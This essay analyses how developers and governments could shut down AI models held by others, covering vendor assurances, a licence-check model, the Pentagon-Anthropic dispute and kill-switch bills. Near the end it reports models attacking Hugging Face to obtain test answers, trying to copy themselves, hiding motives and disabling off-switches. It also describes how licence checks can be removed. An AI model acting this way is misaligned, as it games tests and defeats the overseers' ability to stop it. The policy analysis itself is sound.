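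Changing supplier late can be expensive. In 2021 Unibuss, which runs bus services for Ruter, was close to buying 250 Chinese buses but chose vehicles from the Polish manufacturer Solaris instead. YES-EU, which would have supplied the Chinese buses, has sued. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Leverandør krever halv milliard av Unibuss etter omstridt bussbytte* puts the claim at up to 585 million kroner and names the Chinese manufacturer as CRRC, but Storheim and Bakken (2026), in *Avbestilte kinesiske busser*, a report for the broadcaster NRK, name Yutong.

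YES-EU and Unibuss agree that they never signed a contract, but YES-EU says they had reached a binding deal anyway, and that Unibuss broke it because Ruter objected to a manufacturer partly owned by the Chinese state. Unibuss says it was free to choose. Ruter had raised concerns about human rights and national security, but denies asking Unibuss to change supplier. The trial was due to start on 26 October 2026. Whoever wins, YES-EU's complaint that the tender documents didn't mention Chinese ownership suggests it would be cheaper to state security requirements before anyone bids. The replacement buses have struggled in several of Oslo's recent winters.

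European governments face the same choice with American software on a much larger scale, and their concern grew in 2025 and 2026. The International Criminal Court is already replacing its Microsoft office software, and Airbus is moving some important applications from Amazon's cloud to Scaleway, a French company.

IO+'s *EU wants to exclude U.S. tech. Defense warns of risks* (2026) reports that European defence officials said European cloud and AI technology was eight to ten years behind American systems, and warned that replacing those systems too quickly could create new weaknesses. One official told the Financial Times that Europe would be less secure without American systems.

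The figure of eight to ten years is hard to interpret for products as different as file storage and battlefield software, and armed forces that have built their systems around American suppliers have reason to dread the work of changing them. Still, the problems the officials describe would begin immediately, while an American cut-off might never happen. Airbus's approach of moving some applications first reduces both risks and would show how large the gap is for each use. The defence sector favours developing European alternatives gradually.

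Choosing a European supplier may not protect a customer permanently, because an American company can buy the supplier. The Dutch economics ministry blocked the sale of the cloud company Solvinity to the American firm Kyndryl. Solvinity manages infrastructure for DigiD, the system Dutch residents use to identify themselves to public services online. A customer without a government's power to stop a takeover would need a contract clause that lets it leave if the supplier is sold.

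### What vendors promise in reply

Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir have each tried to reassure customers who fear a shutdown. Customers could check some of these promises more fully than others.

On 31 July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, an AI chip that the company had designed to comply with American export limits. American lawmakers had recently proposed that advanced chips should be able to report their location. Nvidia responded on 5 August with a assurance that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. It said they should not have any, because hackers could exploit a built-in switch.

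A customer could confirm very little of this. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and a hidden function could stay inactive through any practical test. The customer could isolate the chips and monitor their network traffic, which might catch a chip that tried to contact an outside server, but would not expose a lock set to trigger on a particular date, like the one in the Polish train. Nvidia also supplies the software that runs its chips, so a statement that was true in August 2025 might not remain true after an update.

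The best reason to believe Nvidia's statement is that the company could lose customers everywhere if anyone found a kill switch, including customers with nothing to fear from the American government. Within weeks of the statement, Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20. This is not clear evidence that they disbelieved Nvidia, because China also wants to build up its own chipmakers.

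In April 2025, Microsoft responded to European fears by promising to contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It said it would write this commitment into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to continue operating the services if it ever had to stop.

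A government can check much more of this than a Chinese company can check about a chip. It can read the contract and sue if Microsoft breaks it. It could also ask for a rehearsal in which the partners restore a service from the Swiss copy without help from Microsoft's engineers. Without a rehearsal, nobody outside Microsoft can know whether the recovery would succeed or how long it would take.

Microsoft's promise to sue is of limited use in an emergency, because the company might lose and might have to obey the order while the case went on. Anthropic disagreed with the American order of June 2026 but shut off its two models within hours. Microsoft's promise covers orders to suspend services in Europe, so it may not help an individual whom the United States sanctions, as it did the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court.

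Palantir supplies NATO with an AI system, the Maven Smart System, under a €480 million deal from 2025. Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026) reports that Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, told Reuters after the Starshield restrictions in Ukraine that neither Palantir nor the US government could switch Maven off. He called the disruption in Ukraine "extremely concerning". France and Germany have opted out of Maven, and France has built its own system, Arcadia.

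NATO can test this claim more easily than Nvidia's customers can test theirs, provided it controls the computers that run Maven. It could cut every connection to Palantir and keep using the system for several months, longer than any likely licence period. The test might miss a lock set for a later date, so NATO would also need specialists with access to the source code. NATO would also learn from the months without updates how much Maven relies on Palantir's continuing support. Mosley's statement did not address that support, and Washington could order the company to stop it.

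## Which of these controls work on AI models held by others

Palantir can keep its promise to NATO only if NATO controls the computers that run Maven. A developer's power over a copy of an AI model also depends mostly on who runs the machine that holds it. To stop the copy by command, the developer must identify it, reach it, prove the command is genuine and rely on something at the other end to carry it out. The table shows who can do this in each of the five places where a copy can run. A company's own data centre has two rows because a vendor's system installed there is very different from an open model downloaded there.

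| Where the copy runs | Who can identify it | Who can reach it | What proves a command | Who can enforce it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Developer | Developer | Developer's staff log-ins | Developer | Starlink cut-offs |
| Cloud partner | Partner | Partner | A request the partner accepts | Partner | Samsung's phone update, which needed Verizon |
| Company data centre, vendor's system | Vendor | Vendor, while the link is up | Vendor's log-ins | Vendor, or the customer by cutting the power | Remote lock on a tractor |
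| Company data centre, downloaded open model | The company | The company | Nothing from outside | The company | App withdrawn from a store |
| Personal device | Owner, and the app store if the model came in an app | Same | App store's secure connection | App store's software, or the owner | Google's deletion of Android apps |
| Air-gapped government network | The agency | The agency | Nothing from outside | The agency | F-35 without American support |

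The developer controls every step only on its own servers. A cloud partner can stop a model just as quickly, but the developer has to ask, and the partner has its own customers to consider. In June 2026, the two Anthropic models that the US government ordered offline also disappeared from the partners' clouds, so the arrangement has worked at least once. But a partner may refuse, as Verizon refused to send out Samsung's update.

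The vendor's system in a customer's building is the closest match to a tractor with a telematics lock. AWS will install and operate the machines that run Claude on customers' premises, and can presumably stop the model as long as it can reach those machines. The customer could cut the connection, but might lose the model by doing so.

The developer of an open model may not know that a company using a downloaded copy exists. A download site can record who downloaded the file, but not who copied it afterwards. If a model reached a phone or laptop inside an app from Google's or Apple's store, the store's owner may be able to disable that app as it would any other. The command that Google used in 2011 targeted an installed app, and would not have affected a file that the device's owner had saved separately.

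### Switches that belong to other companies

The table covers what developers and holders can do, but other parties can also shut down an AI system. Feldgoise and colleagues divide the equipment behind an AI system into levels, from the chips and buildings that run it to the software and communications links through which it acts. A shutdown can take place at any level, and each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people or companies with the technical control to carry out a shutdown order.

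When someone else runs a downloaded model, the developer owns none of the infrastructure it runs on. The company that rents out the data centre can still cut the power, and an internet provider can still cut the connection. Remotely disabling the copy is therefore possible in many cases, but one of these companies would have to do it, and they have no contract with the developer and may never have heard of the model.

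Companies that rent out machines also tend to have cruder switches than developers do. Feldgoise and colleagues note that an action at any level can be narrow or broad. A network-level action might block one internet address or many, and an infrastructure-level action might disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. A developer can suspend a single account, as Microsoft did with the Israeli unit, because its records show which account is causing trouble. A company renting out machines knows which customer uses which machines but probably not which of them is running the dangerous model, so it may have to turn off everything that customer runs.

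The right switch also depends on the kind of incident. If a criminal uses a commercial model, the developer can block an address, restrict access to the programming interface or stop the software tools through which the model acts. If an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escapes from a closed environment without its operator noticing, the response may require several broad interventions at once, by owners who have to coordinate.

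Whoever issues a shutdown order has to know where the incident comes from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that switch, how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. For copies of a model held by others, finding the source is likely to take longest. Much of the rest could be settled before an emergency. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies have to decide beforehand how they will respond, and that those without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". A list of data-centre operators and their telephone numbers would be a small first step.

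### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute over who controls a delivered model reached the courts. Anthropic had been the first developer to deploy frontier models, the most capable kind, on the US government's classified networks. In contract talks with the Pentagon, it asked to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons from the permitted uses of Claude. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use".

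On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that Anthropic's real aim was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The same day, President Trump told the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. On 4 March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which bars the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations.

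In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published before the formal designation, Anthropic replied that to its knowledge the two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. It said today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. It also argued that the designation could legally cover only work on Pentagon contracts, so contractors could keep using Claude for their other customers.

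A veto over operations would be most dangerous if Anthropic could disable or alter Claude while soldiers were relying on it. According to Axios, Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington in a filing that it has no kill switch and no technical ability to see or control its models after the Pentagon deploys them. The company added that the Pentagon can test models before deployment.

Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the claim is easy to believe for an isolated network, because a remote command needs a connection to reach the model. The Pentagon can also check the claim more easily than Nvidia's Chinese customers can check a chip for a hidden switch, because the Pentagon runs the network and can see whether anything arrives from outside.

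Hegseth's charge makes more sense if it concerns influence that needs no remote connection to the model. For example, a contract can forbid a use, and training can make a model decline certain tasks even after its weights are moved onto a classified network. Tests before deployment should find ordinary refusals, but they might miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, like the lock in the Polish train that took effect on certain dates.

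Anthropic can also refuse to supply the next model. Axios reports that the Trump administration was moving to deploy Anthropic's new Mythos model across the federal government while the Pentagon was calling the company a risk in court. The government can keep running the old model, but it evidently wants the new one. Trump also allowed agencies six months to stop using Anthropic's models, which suggests that leaving a supplier takes time even when the supplier can't turn anything off.

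The courts initially split. A federal judge in northern California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March. The appeals court in Washington, hearing a parallel case, refused to pause the designation and scheduled a hearing for 19 May. In the meantime, Anthropic could not join new Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies. Both rulings were interim, and neither settled how much control a developer may keep over a model it has delivered.

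### A licence check at a thousand sites

A licence check would give a developer some control over copies that it cannot reach. Suppose that a thousand sites hold a model's weights and each must renew its licence every 30 days, with renewal dates spread evenly over that period. Twenty sites have secretly removed the check. The government orders the developer to stop the model everywhere, and the developer stops issuing renewals.

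The other 980 sites stop as their licences run out. After *t* days, for any *t* up to 30, the number of sites still running is

20 + 980 × (1 − *t*/30).

This gives 510 sites on day 15 and 20 on day 30. The next table compares other arrangements, assuming nobody stops voluntarily.

| | Running after 1 day | After 15 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights with a one-day licence | 20 | 20 | 20 |
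| Weights with a 30-day licence | 967 | 510 | 20 |
| Weights with no check | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

However, the shorter licence makes accidents worse. If the licence server failed for three days and sites renewed only on the last day, 98 sites would lose the model under the 30-day licence, compared with all 980 under the one-day licence. A hospital might reasonably refuse to install a model on those terms, while a government worried about a fast-moving attack would find two weeks far too long to wait. The developer could reduce the conflict by letting sites renew well before the licence expires, but each site would then have more time left on its licence when a stop order arrived.

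The 20 sites that removed the check matter out of proportion to their number, because anyone who removed it had a reason to and may be the person the order was meant to stop. Most of the other 980 would probably have stopped if the developer had asked, since they had kept to their contracts so far. The check is still useful against a holder who would like to disobey but lacks the skill to remove it, and against one who puts off complying.

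Twenty may also be too low. If each of those sites gave a copy to one new site every 30 days, and the new sites did the same, 40 sites would be running the model on day 60 and 80 on day 90. Counting sites could also mislead because a single large data centre can run more copies of the model than hundreds of small offices.

A competent engineer can easily delete a check that runs in ordinary software beside the weights. Security hardware on the chip is much harder to defeat, but only new chips could have it.

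### Where the comparison with tractors and books fails

The dealer in Melitopol knew which harvesters were missing, and the thieves could not copy them. Someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so the developer may not notice that anything was taken. If the developer disables one copy, it can't be sure that no others exist.

Unlike an F-35, model weights do not wear out or need spare parts. The chips that run them eventually fail, but the owner can move the file to other machines without the developer's help. After the developer cuts off support, the model becomes outdated but keeps all the capabilities it had, including any that could help somebody attack a power grid.

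In practice, a developer cannot recall a model after publishing it for download. Google deleted apps from phones through its connection to them, but the developer of an open model has no such connection to the people who downloaded it. The developer can remove the file from the download site and ask everyone to delete their copies, but it cannot enforce the request or find out how many people complied.

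Unlike a tractor or a book, an AI model may also act to avoid being disabled. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, to get the answer sheets. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have also been caught trying to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable an off-switch. The looters near Grozny had to find consultants to get round the lock, but a capable model with access to its own software might do that work itself.

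A model might block a stop command or delete a check in software it can edit, but it could not forge a licence renewal. This favours fail-closed designs, in which the chip enforces the licence and stops running the model if it is not renewed. Vermeer of RAND has explored "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down and disrupt a model already loose on unknown computers. Hall calls the idea far more speculative than cutting the power or the network, and it would mean releasing a second autonomous system to deal with the first.

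### What still gives developers and governments some control

A stolen or escaped model still needs computers to run on. The largest models need many data-centre chips, which are expensive and hard to get in quantity, and use a lot of electricity. Suppliers of these computers are easier to identify than the people who might hold a copy of the weights, so a government that cannot recall the weights may still be able to prevent most holders from using them.

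This advantage is likely to shrink for any given level of capability. As developers compress their models, an equally capable successor to a model that needs a data centre today may fit on an office computer. Until new chips enforce licences, a government would also need data-centre operators to cooperate, and some of them are in countries that would refuse.

Customers also want newer versions, so a developer can promise the next model only to sites that keep the licence check working and let the developer verify this. The 20 sites in the example above would then lose every later version, a serious loss for a bank or a software company because the field moves so quickly. Losing updates would not worry a criminal who needed the model for one attack, and this incentive weakens whenever a rival publishes an open model that is nearly as good.

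### What the bills would require of outside copies

American proposals for AI kill switches mostly cover models that developers run themselves. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, reports that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the best-known one after the attack on Hugging Face. Congress lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee in mid-September.

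Under the text of the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company has to meet three conditions to be covered:

- it operates the technology, or a system that contains it;
- it offers the technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A company would be covered only if its model took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access to it, and suspend individual accounts.

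These conditions fit hosted access well. They may also cover a large cloud partner, since it operates the model and sells access to it. The duty would then fall on the company that can shut the model off. The conditions don't cover a company that runs a downloaded model only for its own staff, or a developer that publishes weights and sells no hosted service, however capable the model is.

The harder case is a developer that both runs its model and publishes the weights. The bill would require it to be able to stop "inference of a covered technology of such covered entity", where inference means running a trained model. This most naturally refers to the copies that the company runs. If it also covered published copies, no developer of an open model could comply. The bill would have the homeland security department update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, and the department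 would have to consider how the developer makes the weights available. The department could therefore decide by rule whether the requirement covers published copies.

Classified networks raise a similar problem because the bill does not exempt government copies. Read broadly, it would require Anthropic to build a kill switch into the Pentagon's copies, which Anthropic told a court do not have that kind of switch.

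In an emergency, the secretary of homeland security could order a covered company to act, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the weights and notify each operator and user as far as practicable. The duty to notify is the only one that seems to extend to outside copies. A company that failed to carry out the emergency provisions could face costs of up to $20 million a day.

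Another proposal in Congress, Senate bill 5417, would also require AI kill switches, according to Feldgoise and colleagues. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) lists two more House bills from September, the AI Emergency Button Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act. The second would have the federal standards institute, NIST, develop guidelines for controlling AI agents. One of its supporters, Josh Gottheimer, complained that nobody can see the agents running in American networks or verify who built them. Identifying agents is the right place to start with copies held by others, because nobody can use a switch without knowing which copy to stop.

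California's bills have more openly limited shutdown provisions to models that developers control. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, developers would have needed a shutdown capability only for models "they themselves control". The analysis also said that models downloaded by open-source users would contain no permanent kill switch. The bill's successor, SB 53, was milder as it stood in mid-2025. According to a later Assembly analysis, developers would have to disclose whether they could shut down models under their control, but would have no duty to keep that ability.

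Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes it as a revival of parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. The order is addressed to state agencies, so it does not itself require developers to do anything about copies of their models, whether or not they control those copies. Newsom also asked a group of experts how companies and the state could make sure that dangerous models can be shut down.

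The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the summary in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would need verified protocols for shutting down "their models", and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state could use this power when companies refuse to contain a system themselves, and that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down. As with Microsoft's backup plan, a demonstration is better than a promise. But "their models" could mean the copies a company runs or every copy of a model it made, and a developer could demonstrate a shutdown only of the copies it runs.

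The recommendations need legislation. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### Objections to the proposed powers

Two articles in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, object more to the lack of rules for using the technology than to the technology itself. Alan Rozenshtein wrote his after the US government used export controls to take Anthropic's models offline in June. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, it may use that power. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in October, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) found it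 still dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified.

The House bill addresses some of this by naming the official who decides, requiring action "proportionate" to the incident and calling for a report to Congress. The company may ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and may go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. These are better terms than Anthropic had in June, when the letter it received gave no details of the security concern. But a request for reconsideration does not suspend the order, and the request fails if the secretary has not answered after five days. Only the company has these rights, so a hospital that depended on the model would have to rely on the company to appeal.

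The bill is weakest on when a shutdown is justified. The secretary must find that an incident has already occurred, whereas Stan describes the trigger as a judgement that a system could cause "catastrophic harm". The bill's requirement is less strict than it sounds, because the list of incidents includes any case outside testing in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. One example is a model that acts against instructions in a "high-stakes context", regardless of how much damage it does. Current models do this often enough that a secretary who wanted to shut one down could probably find an incident. The main protection might then be the requirement of proportionality, which a court would have to interpret.

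Others object that the switch itself would be dangerous. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that compulsory switches would threaten critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption chip that the US government would have been able to access through stored keys. The Washington Examiner article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further. The attack on Viasat's modems supports their general point, because it came through a legitimate management system.

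For hosted models, the bill would add little new danger. Developers can already stop the models on their own servers, and so could an intruder with enough access. The objection becomes much stronger if lawmakers try to cover copies held by others. They would have to require a switch in the chips or in the software around the weights at every site that holds a copy. An intruder who took control of that switch could stop the models at hospitals, banks and government offices that had chosen to run their own so that nobody else could turn them off.
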